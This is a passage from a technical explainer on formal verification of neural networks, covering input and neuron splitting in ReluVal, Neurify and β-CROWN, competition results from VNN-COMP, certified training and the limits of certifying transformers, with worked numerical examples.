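For b between 0 and 1, putting in the old bound of 3 for p + q gives 3(1 − b) + 2b = 3 − b. At b = 1 the bound is 2, which is exact. Gradient steps can adjust b just as they adjust the slopes. Kaulen and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. (The β in its name refers to β-CROWN, which brings case splits into the same calculation.)

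Other work replaces the separate ranges for each neuron with a constraint on a whole layer. This is most useful for L2 regions. If the weighted sums of a layer with n neurons fill a ball, giving each sum its own interval replaces the ball with a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 neurons. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that α-CROWN's lines are as good as possible once a layer's sums are bounded by a box, so the looseness at that layer comes from the box.

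An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A layer's weights usually stretch and rotate the region, so this ellipsoid can be far too large in some directions, and the method works well mainly for networks trained to keep the stretching small. Chiu and colleagues instead keep the stretched and rotated shape. For an L2 input region, this shape describes the first layer's weighted sums exactly, and in later layers its only errors come from earlier layers. Chiu and colleagues also let the slopes of both lines that bound each ReLU vary, so that the bounds can be tightened over the smaller region.

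Enforcing these constraints in full would require semidefinite programming, which handles quadratic constraints but is too slow for large networks. Chiu and colleagues instead use simpler conditions that still guarantee a valid bound and can be computed on graphics processors. On five image classifiers trained without limits on stretching, their method improved verified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust) by 17% to 57.5% over the best previous methods. When they also split the problem into cases, the improvement was 27% to 63.5%.

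## Splitting the problem until it is proved or refuted

When the bounds over a whole region are too wide to settle a property, a verifier can divide the region into parts and bound each one separately. This is called branch and bound. The property holds for the region if it holds for every part, and a counterexample in any part refutes it. ReluVal cuts the input box into smaller boxes, while Neurify splits the problem into two cases, one with an unstable neuron fixed as on and the other with it fixed as off.

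### ReluVal's loop

ReluVal starts with the whole input box and works as follows:

1. Compute symbolic bounds on the output over the box. If they satisfy the property, this box needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a sample point, by default the middle of the box. If the output violates the property, report the point as a counterexample and stop.
3. If it does not, cut the box in half along one input.
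4. Go back to step 1 with each half.

ReluVal continues until no boxes are left, which proves the property, or until it times out. The boxes are independent, so different processor cores can work on them in parallel.

The choice of input in step 3 affects only the speed. To make it, ReluVal estimates how strongly each input influences the output, which Wang and colleagues call influence analysis. It works back from the output and computes, for each input, an interval containing every gradient that the output can have in the box. An always-on ReLU has a gradient of 1, an always-off ReLU has a gradient of 0, and an unstable one contributes the interval [0, 1]. In the small network h1 is always on and h2 is unstable, so the gradients are

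for x: 2 − [0, 1] = [1, 2]

for y: 3 − [0, 1] = [2, 3].

For each input, ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute gradient by the width of the input's interval, then cuts the interval with the highest product. The product is 2 × 2 = 4 for x and 3 × 4 = 12 for y, so the first cut is at y = 3.

The lower half, with y in [1, 3], has an upper bound of 21, which is within the limit of 25. The upper half still has an upper bound of 27. Its middle point, (5, 4), gives f = 21, so it is not a counterexample. The products are now 4 for x and 3 × 2 = 6 for y, and ReluVal cuts y again, at 4. That leaves three boxes, each with x in [4, 6]:

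| Range of y | Range of x + y − 8 | h2 | Upper expression for f | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | [−3, 1] | Unstable | 2x + 3y | 21 |
| [3, 4] | [−1, 2] | Unstable | 2x + 3y | 24 |
| [4, 5] | [0, 3] | Always on | x + 2y + 8 | 24 |

All three bounds are below 25, which proves f ≤ 25. In the first two boxes, the approximation of h2 is as poor as before, but y can no longer reach 5. In the third box, h2 is always on, so ReluVal keeps h2's expression and the bound is exact.

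Splitting only x would never have worked. However narrow the range of x, the box that contains x = 6 also contains (6, 1), where h2 is off, and (6, 5), where it is on, so h2 stays unstable and the bound stays at 27.

Wang and colleagues found that, compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order, influence analysis reduced the average number of successive cuts by only 10.85% but the running time by up to 96.04%. Each extra level of cuts can double the number of boxes, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of time.

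One weakness of the rule is that an input can strongly influence the output without causing any error in the bounds. If the small network's output were f + 10x, the products would be 24 for x and 12 for y. ReluVal would cut x first, although symbolic intervals already handle the term 10x exactly. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) makes this criticism of gradient-based rules in general. Its verifier estimates how much each input, and each neuron's approximation error, contributes to the size of the computed output set. It then splits the input or neuron with the highest estimate, so it can alternate between the two kinds of split.

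### The monotonicity shortcut

The gradient intervals sometimes make splitting the box unnecessary. In the small network both intervals, [1, 2] and [2, 3], are positive, so f increases with x and with y throughout the box. Its minimum is at the corner (4, 1), where f = 11, and its maximum is at (6, 5), where f = 24. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact range, [11, 24].

If the output is monotonic in only some of the inputs, ReluVal replaces the interval for each of those inputs with its two endpoints and continues to split the other intervals. Wang and colleagues report that this hardly changed the depth of the search but reduced the average running time by 16.91%.

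The shortcut works for a limit on a single quantity, but a violation may require several conditions at once. Property φ3, for an intruder straight ahead, fails only where the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any of the other four scores. As one input grows, the score for weak left might rise relative to clear of conflict while the score for weak right falls. The violations could then all lie in the middle of the interval, and checking only its ends would miss them.

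### How fast the bounds converge

Cutting an input box finely enough makes the bounds as accurate as desired. To show this, Wang and colleagues use a constant L such that the computed output range of any box is at most L times as wide as the box. They write this as w(F(X)) ≤ L·w(X), where w(X) is the width of the widest input interval. If each interval is cut into N equal pieces and the results are combined, the computed range is wider than the true range by at most

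2L·w(X)/N.

Each small box has width w(X)/N, so its computed range is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That range contains at least one true output, so it cannot extend beyond the true range by more than its own width. The factor of 2 allows for an error at each end.

For the small network with plain intervals, L = 7 is enough, since h1 contributes at most 5 times the width of the box and h2 at most 2 times. The widest interval, that of y, has width 4, so the upper bound is at most 24 + 28/N. Guaranteeing a bound of 25 requires N = 28.

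The difficulty is the number of boxes. Cutting the range of each of d inputs into N pieces makes Nᵈ boxes, which is 28² = 784 here. ReluVal needed only three, because its symbolic bounds are tighter and it cuts only the boxes that are still undecided. Even so, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with d. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, doubling N halves the error bound but multiplies the number of boxes by 32. For a digit image with 784 pixels, cutting every pixel's range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

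The formula in the ReluVal paper doesn't show this growth because it combines only N boxes. It joins the first piece of every input into one box, the second piece of every input into another, and so on. With N = 2, the small network's two boxes would be x in [4, 5] with y in [1, 3], and x in [5, 6] with y in [3, 5], which leaves half the region unchecked. The theorem needs all Nᵈ boxes. ReluVal's procedure does cover the whole region because it keeps both halves after every cut.

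### When bisection never finishes

Convergence does not guarantee an answer. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds some limit. If the largest output is below the limit, splitting will eventually make the boxes small enough to prove the property. If some input gives an output above the limit, so do all nearby inputs, and the midpoint of a small enough box will be one of them, which refutes the property. If the largest output equals the limit, the property is true but may never be proved, because the error may keep shrinking without reaching zero.

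A network with one input shows how this can happen:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) + 2, for x in [−1, 2].

The second neuron is always on, so f(x) = ReLU(x) − x, which is 0 for positive x and −x for negative x. The property f ≥ 0 is true, with no margin. In any box that contains both negative and positive x, ReluVal uses 0 as the lower expression for the first neuron, so the lower expression for f is −x and the lower bound is minus the right end of the box. Repeated halving around 0 gives the boxes [−1, 2], [−1, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.5] and [−0.25, 0.125], with lower bounds of −2, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.125. No cut lands on 0, so bisection alone never proves the property.

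Exact ties like this are probably rare in trained networks, and the number of boxes is a far more common obstacle. But ties do arise when ReluVal maps where a property holds, because any box on the border between safe and unsafe inputs contains one. Wang and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network that was supposed to advise "strong right", varying only the distance, from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces, proved the property for 163,915 of them, found counterexamples in 98,229, and left one undecided. The network gave the correct advisory up to 6,402.36 feet and failed beyond that, so the undecided piece is presumably where the advisory changes.

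### Splitting on a neuron

Bisection works badly on images, because halving the range of one pixel leaves hundreds of others as wide as before. Neurify instead splits on unstable neurons, a technique that Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement. It first bounds the output using its parallel lines and asks a linear solver for an input at which those bounds allow a violation. If there is none, the property holds. Otherwise, Neurify runs the real network on the solver's input. If the output does not violate the property, the input was a false alarm and Neurify refines the bounds:

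1. Among the unstable neurons, pick the one with the largest output gradient.
2. Split the problem into a case where that neuron's weighted sum is positive and a case where it is zero or negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation.
3. Give each case to the linear solver, with the condition on the neuron as an extra constraint. If violations still seem possible, test the solver's input again and, if necessary, split on another neuron.

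On the small network, Neurify's upper bound is 25.5, reached at (6, 5). The network's output there is 24, so the apparent violation of f ≤ 25 is a false alarm, and Neurify splits on h2. The two cases are paths A and B from symbolic execution, on which f is at most 24 and 20 respectively. This proves f ≤ 25 with one split, where ReluVal needed two cuts. The same method proves f ≥ 0 for the network that bisection could not settle, because splitting at x = 0 makes both cases exact.

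Unlike bisection, neuron splitting must end. Once Neurify has split on all n unstable neurons, no relaxation error remains, and there are at most 2ⁿ cases, which are the same activation patterns that symbolic execution lists. Ideally, the bounds settle most cases long before that. Wang and colleagues note that, for most networks, only a small proportion of the neurons are unstable over a given input range.

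Refinement helped Neurify decide more cases on a convolutional digit classifier with about 4,800 ReLUs, tested on 100 random images. When each pixel could change by up to 5, linear relaxation alone left 58 images undecided. Adding refinement reduced this to 12, with proofs for 86 images and counterexamples for 2. With changes of up to 25, refinement reduced the undecided images from 100 to 45, but it found counterexamples for all 55 decided images, so the gain over these larger regions came from finding real violations faster, not from proofs.

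Another test used ReluVal with the same linear relaxation as Neurify, so the two programs differed mainly in how they split the problem. ReluVal, which splits the input ranges, usually timed out when the allowed pixel changes were large.

### Using the condition in the bounds

Fixing a neuron as on or off may help little if the verifier doesn't also restrict the inputs to those that put the neuron in that state. Backward substitution, as in CROWN, bounds an expression over the whole input box. In the off case of h2, the expression is 2x + 3y, and its maximum over the box is still 27, at (6, 5), which is outside the off case. Neurify uses a linear solver, which can exclude that point with the constraint x + y ≤ 8, but calling a solver for every case is slow.

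β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, builds the condition into the expression instead. In the off case, 8 − x − y is never negative. Adding a multiple of it therefore never lowers the expression at any point in the case, and for any β ≥ 0,

2x + 3y ≤ 2x + 3y + β(8 − x − y) = (2 − β)x + (3 − β)y + 8β.

The right side is linear, so the verifier can find its maximum over the whole box in the usual way. The result is a valid upper bound for the off case, and it depends on β:

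| β | Expression | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x + 3y | 27 |
| 1 | x + 2y + 8 | 24 |
| 2 | y + 16 | 21 |
| 3 | −x + 24 | 20 |
| 4 | −2x − y + 32 | 23 |

The bound improves because the added term is negative at points outside the case. At (6, 5) the term equals −3β, which lowers the false maximum. At β = 3 the bound is 20, the exact maximum for the off case, and larger values of β loosen the bound. Setting β = 1 is enough to prove f ≤ 25.

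β-CROWN uses one such multiplier for each split neuron and adjusts them by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the relaxation. Every nonnegative value gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any step. As with α-CROWN, the best values match a linear solver's result if the bounds on the weighted sums stay fixed, and β-CROWN can do better by tightening those bounds too.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose one neuron is on only if x + y ≥ 8 and another is off only if x + y ≤ 7. Inputs in the box can meet either condition but not both. Adding β(x + y − 8) and β(7 − x − y) to any expression changes it by −β, so the upper bound falls without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case. CROWN without these terms cannot detect such contradictions, and Wang and colleagues point out that splitting neurons with CROWN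 alone is therefore incomplete. They prove that β-CROWN with neuron splitting is complete.

β-CROWN was tested on 100 robustness properties of a small photograph classifier, with a time limit of one hour each. An older verifier that used a linear solver averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. It examined about 510,000 cases per property, compared with about 1,000 for the older verifier, so it was faster because it handled each case more quickly. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor and the older verifier's figures are the ones its developers published. A verifier by Xu and colleagues, which also uses a graphics processor but leaves the split conditions out of its bounds, averaged 695 seconds and timed out on 17%.

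### When each kind of split pays

When a network has few inputs, splitting the range of one input narrows the range of every weighted sum that depends on it, which can make many neurons stable at once. The same split changes almost nothing in an image with hundreds of pixels, because each pixel contributes only a little to any weighted sum. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes input splitting as an early approach that becomes intractable for images, and neuron splitting as one that scales better. Li and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests of neuron splitting because input splitting already works well there.

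The amount of splitting needed depends on how many quantities can vary independently, which may be far fewer than the number of inputs. In the brightness test on the self-driving network, 30,000 inputs all change by the same amount. Wang and colleagues could therefore check the property by repeatedly halving one interval, the range of the brightness change.

Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu, but it used tighter bounds as well as a different way of splitting. We therefore cannot infer from the speedup which kind of split is better for networks with few inputs.

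### Choosing the neuron

A network may have thousands of unstable neurons, and splitting the wrong one early can leave two subproblems, each almost as hard as the original. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, then picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds each split would produce, and picks the best split. In the β-CROWN tests on the same classifier, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

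Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this idea by simulating two splits in a row before making a choice. In the verifier Marabou, their score rewards splits that make many other neurons stable in both cases. If a split fixes a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing 9 neurons in one case and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while fixing 5 in each scores about 2.3. Balance matters because the verifier has to solve both cases, and an easy one helps little if the other is still hard. If the simulation shows that a neuron is on in both cases, it is on everywhere, and Marabou can treat it as stable from then on.

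Simulating splits takes time, so Davis and colleagues use lookahead only near the start of the search. On one easy problem it increased Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but on a hard one it reduced the time from 538 to 66 seconds. Lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, but on some digit classifiers the number barely changed or fell slightly. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead reduced the time by about 15% to 24% on problems that needed splitting, and the number of solved problems rose from 617 to 619 out of 1,072.

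Li and colleagues use the false alarm to choose which neuron to split. They find the input at which the relaxed bound is worst, then look for neurons whose upper line is far above the ReLU at that input. In their example of two neurons with ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4], the weighted sums at that input are 8 and 0, and the upper lines are too high by 1 and 2. The second neuron is therefore the better one to split, even though its range is narrower. They don't count errors in the lower lines, because the verifier can already reduce those by adjusting the lines' slopes.

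On one photograph classifier, this rule needed an average of 8 splits, compared with 1,699 for BaBSR. But on another, it raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884, although the median fell from 5 to 4. A few very hard problems account for most of the splits, so a rule can be better on most problems and still have a worse average. FSB needed fewer splits on average than either rule on all four classifiers tested, though its simulations sometimes made it slower overall.

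Properties that compare two runs of a network may need their own splitting rules. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* compares splits based on how the two runs are related with splits on individual neurons. The relational splits solved 67 ACAS Xu problems, while two versions that used individual splits solved 9 and 12. This gain is much larger than the others, perhaps because rules designed for a single network don't account for the relation between the runs.

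### Skipping cases and reusing results

A verifier normally computes new bounds after every split, even though most of these attempts at a proof fail. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that skips many of these attempts by splitting several neurons at once. Along one sequence of splits, the method increases the number of splits exponentially until the bounds prove the resulting case. It then searches back for the fewest splits that still allow a proof, because a proof with fewer conditions covers more inputs. A second version estimates this number from how quickly the bounds are improving. On 500 problems with digit and photograph classifiers, these methods reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

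The search relies on each split tightening the bounds, but in α,β-CROWN a split can loosen them because the verifier optimises its slopes again afterwards. On five networks, Ren and colleagues found that between 0.1% and 3.4% of splits made the bound worse. Most of these setbacks disappeared after the next split.

The order in which a verifier visits the cases matters mainly when the property is false, because it can stop at the first counterexample. To prove a true property, it has to deal with every case, whatever the order.

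Verifiers can also reuse results from cases they have already settled. Elsaleh and colleagues store impossible combinations of on and off neurons, called conflicts, for later queries. If neuron a cannot be on while neuron b is off, the verifier can skip the case with b off whenever it fixes a as on. A new query can reuse a conflict only if its input region and its set of violating outputs are no larger than those of the query that produced the conflict. In a search for the largest safe change to an image, for example, a query can reuse conflicts from larger changes but not from smaller ones.

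The benefit of reusing conflicts depends on how closely the queries are related. Elsaleh and colleagues tested it on 491 spacecraft-docking queries that needed input splitting, where each smaller box could inherit every conflict from the box it came from. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In the search for the largest safe change to digit images, it fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a third test, they searched for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a prediction. Reusing conflicts reduced their average size only from 848.5 to 844.2, and only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any reusable conflicts.

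Shorter conflicts would help more, because a conflict involving two neurons rules out far more cases than one involving twenty. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggests a way to find them by removing unnecessary steps from a verifier's proof that a case contains no violation. The remaining steps could show which on and off choices the proof depends on, although none of the verifiers the paper surveys derives conflicts from proofs in this way.

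## What has been certified, and at what cost

Wang and colleagues first tested ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks, where they could compare it directly with Reluplex. They checked the ten properties from the Reluplex paper and five of their own. ReluVal produced a conclusive result for all fifteen, while Reluplex timed out on four. On φ1, the property about a distant, slow intruder, Reluplex had not finished after more than five days, while ReluVal took about four hours.

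### Running times on ACAS Xu

The ReluVal paper reports an average speedup of 200 times over Reluplex, but the gain varied enormously between properties. The table gives running times in seconds for six of the fifteen properties. The last column comes from later tests of Neurify on the same properties.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | ReluVal's speedup | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
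| φ2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 | 16,492 |
| φ3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 | 601 |
| φ1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 | 459 |
| φ5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 | 21 |
| φ6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 | 1.5 |
| φ12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 24,580 | 0.13 |

The fifteen speedups have an arithmetic mean of about 2,300, mostly because of φ12, a geometric mean of about 120 and a median of 107, so none of the usual averages comes to 200. Someone who had to check the whole list would care more about the total time, which was at least 17 days for Reluplex and about two days for ReluVal. The ratio is 8.5, and it would be higher if Reluplex had finished the remaining four properties. φ2 alone took two-thirds of ReluVal's time.

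Some of the speedup also comes from using multiple processor cores. ReluVal can give each box to a different core, whereas Wang and colleagues describe solvers like Reluplex as hard to run in parallel.

Within ReluVal, the symbolic expressions mattered most. Compared with plain intervals and bisection, they reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. The time fell much more because each successive cut can double the number of boxes. Going from twenty cuts to ten, for example, reduces the number of boxes from at most about a million to at most about a thousand.

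Neurify's sloping lines cut the total time for the fifteen properties from two days to a little over five hours. Wang and colleagues measured an average speedup of 20 times over ReluVal, with a maximum of 45 times on φ11. Neurify was slightly slower on φ12, which took ReluVal only a tenth of a second.

### Finding violations and mapping safe ranges

ReluVal also found violations in all 40 of the ACAS Xu cases used to test the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack found them in 10 cases with 20 random seeds, 17 with 30 and 21 with 40, and missed 61% on average over the five runs. The comparison favors ReluVal, because the networks have only five inputs and every case was known to contain a violation. An attack can still be the better tool for an image classifier, where bisection soon produces too many boxes.

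The map of safe and unsafe distances described in the previous section had about 262,000 pieces, each less than half an inch wide. In a second test, the violations fell into two ranges of one input, from −0.2 to −0.186 and from −0.103 to 0, with safe values in between. A designer could use such a map to hand control to another system wherever the network fails.

However, the distance test held the other four inputs fixed. Mapping all five at the same resolution would take about 10²⁷ pieces. The test also set the ownship's speed to 10, apparently in feet per second, which is below the networks' minimum of 100. The test is better read as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about real encounters.

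### Digits, malware and driving

ReluVal's digit classifier had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and an accuracy of 98.28%. The paper reports that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images for pixel changes of up to 5. That figure probably combines the same 1,000 images at five sizes of change. If so, after subtracting the 956 and 721 proofs for changes of 1 and 2, only about 290 proofs remain from 3,000 attempts at sizes 3, 4 and 5. This fits the paper's remark that the share of images verified falls quickly towards zero. Timeouts became more common as the changes grew, so an image without a proof is not necessarily vulnerable.

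Neurify could handle larger networks. The largest was the self-driving network, with 10,276 ReLUs. The table shows the results for its ten test images, with a one-hour limit per property and the same 30-degree tolerance.

| Largest change to any pixel | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, a change of 8 is hard to see. The violations are therefore at least as informative as the proofs, since each of the ten images had a faint alteration that would turn the car more than 30 degrees off its original course. The network did better when the whole image changed in one way. Neurify proved the property for all ten images when the contrast changed by 1%. When the contrast could fall by as much as half, it proved the property for one image, found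 violations in two and left seven undecided. Ten images are too few to estimate how often the network would fail on the road.

The Android malware detectors had far more inputs, 545,334, but only 100 to 400 ReLUs. On the smallest detector, Neurify proved all 100 test apps safe at the tightest limit on the attacker's changes. At the loosest limit it proved 77 safe and found violations in 12. These figures swap the "safe" and "violated" labels in the paper's detailed table, which lists 100 violations at the tightest limit and 77 at the loosest. That cannot be right, because any change allowed under the tightest limit is also allowed under the loosest. The totals in the paper's summary table also match the detailed table only if the labels are swapped.

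### The competition results

The ACAS Xu properties are no longer much of a challenge. In the 2025 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network, or at most about six hours in total. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT solved all but one. nnenum ran without a graphics processor, so faster graphics hardware cannot be the only reason for the progress since 2018. MathWorks now includes a worked example of checking these networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in the documentation for MATLAB, its commercial package for technical computing.

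α,β-CROWN came first overall in 2025, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The winner has a direct connection to ReluVal, since VNN-COMP (2021) lists two of ReluVal's developers, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, as members of the α,β-CROWN team. The tool won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. They added a step that cuts away parts of a subproblem where no violation is possible. The team says this more than halved the running time on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers.

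In the main track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems. All 124 it left unsolved involved image classifiers, and 71 came from one benchmark of photographs in 100 classes.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the first four places in the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
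|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

Each benchmark counts equally towards the score, however many problems it contains, and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one gains. Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than a verifier that several universities had been improving for years. It combines known techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound, with a fast solver for graphics processors that its developers think may be new.

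α,β-CROWN's share of solved problems was 95% in 2025 and 94% in 2026. This does not mean that progress has stopped, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and took in several of the harder ones.

The ninth-placed tool, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much the more elaborate methods add. It runs an attack to search for counterexamples, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting anything. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, ordinary attacks seem to find most of the violations in these benchmarks, while most of the proofs seem to need more than one pass of bounds.

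### What makes a property hard to prove

The number of parameters (weights and biases) in a neural network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify, as α,β-CROWN's results from 2025 show. Even so, people often describe progress in verification by the size of the largest network that a tool can handle.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
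| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom, indoor camera images | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet-16, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGGNet-16 problems and less than two-thirds of the transformer problems. Part of the difference arises because the last two benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could already prove robust. The percentages on those benchmarks would be higher for randomly chosen images.

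How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many inputs can vary than on how many parameters it has. The two-level lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes however large the network is. Most of their weights are also zero. VGGNet-16 has far more inputs, but in some of its properties only one pixel can vary and the other 150,000 or so values are fixed.

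The width of each input's range also affects whether a proof succeeds. The MetaRoom images have thousands of pixels, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, so each pixel stays within a very narrow range. For the driving network, the rate of successful proofs fell from five in ten to one in ten when the allowed change doubled from 1 to 2.

Both factors work partly through the number of unstable neurons. A benchmark called ReluSplitter isolates this cause by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. ReluVal's original example, where the output is ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), shows why this makes proofs harder. The first neuron is always on and its weighted sum lies between 11 and 27. Its output therefore equals

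ReLU(2x + 3y − 19) − ReLU(19 − 2x − 3y) + 19.

The new network gives the same output for every input in the box, but it has two unstable neurons in place of one stable neuron. ReluVal bounds each of them by the constants 0 and 8. The computed output range grows from [6, 16] to [0, 22], so ReluVal can no longer prove that the output stays within 20. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter problems, some of which were built from ACAS Xu networks that it could otherwise verify completely.

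A property is also harder to certify when the true outputs come close to the limit, because the bounds must be tighter. φ1 and φ2 cover the same input region, which describes a distant, slow intruder, but Neurify took 459 seconds on φ1 for 45 networks and 16,492 seconds on φ2 for 34 of them. The extra time must come from the output condition. φ1 compares one score with a fixed threshold, while φ2 compares it with the other four scores, which are probably much closer to it.

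### Networks trained to be certified

Certified training builds a verifier's bounds into the training of a network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Certified training calculates the loss from the lowest score the correct label could get, and the highest scores the other labels could get, according to bounds that hold over a whole region around each training image. If the correct label's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, the network is proven to choose the correct label everywhere in that region.

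Plain interval bounds are so loose that training on them alone tends to sacrifice a lot of accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

(1 − a) × (loss at an input found by an attack) + a × (loss from interval bounds).

A small value of a usually gives a more accurate network but leaves more of the proving to a slower verifier afterwards. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way and then checked by α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each. Certified accuracy is another name for verified accuracy. Accuracy figures are rounded to whole percentages.

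| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 84% | 66% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57% | 35% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 58% | 35% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41% | 28% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 42% | 28% | 4.0% |

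Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. The best ordinary networks exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% for the standard network trained for changes of 2/255, though part of that gap comes from differences in the networks' designs. Comparing the two standard CIFAR-10 networks is fairer. Training for changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 26 percentage points, and a change of 8/255 is still barely visible.

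Certification also takes a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 attempted proofs, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. These attempts alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another.

The undecided images also make the networks hard to compare. For changes of 2/255, certified accuracy is 60% for the wide network and 66% for the standard one. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, those figures would rise to 75% and 73%. The wide network may be less robust or just harder to verify.

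### How far certification reaches for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply together numbers that all depend on the input, and they use softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Fixing every ReLU as on or off therefore does not make the network linear. A verifier must also put linear bounds on the products and the softmax, and it may have to split their ranges repeatedly.

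The competition's vision transformers are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel attention calculations) per layer. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales numbers by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends. For changes of 1/255 per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025, PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT proved 67. No tool found a counterexample, but the designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded.

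Vision transformers, like other networks, are much easier to certify when fewer inputs vary. Another benchmark includes them in a system that generates and then evaluates pictures of a vehicle ahead. Only five inputs vary: the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. Three tools solved all 21 problems.

The properties in the safeNLP text benchmark cover only a small classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, not Sentence-BERT, the transformer that produces its input embeddings. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties, proving only 433 and disproving the other 647, although the developers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks within the same kind of box.

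None of the main-track benchmarks in 2026 required a proof about a complete language model. *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper by NeuralSAT's developers that Ladner and colleagues cite, begins work on such proofs, and its subtitle describes it as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models. The vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions.

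## Checking that a certificate can be trusted

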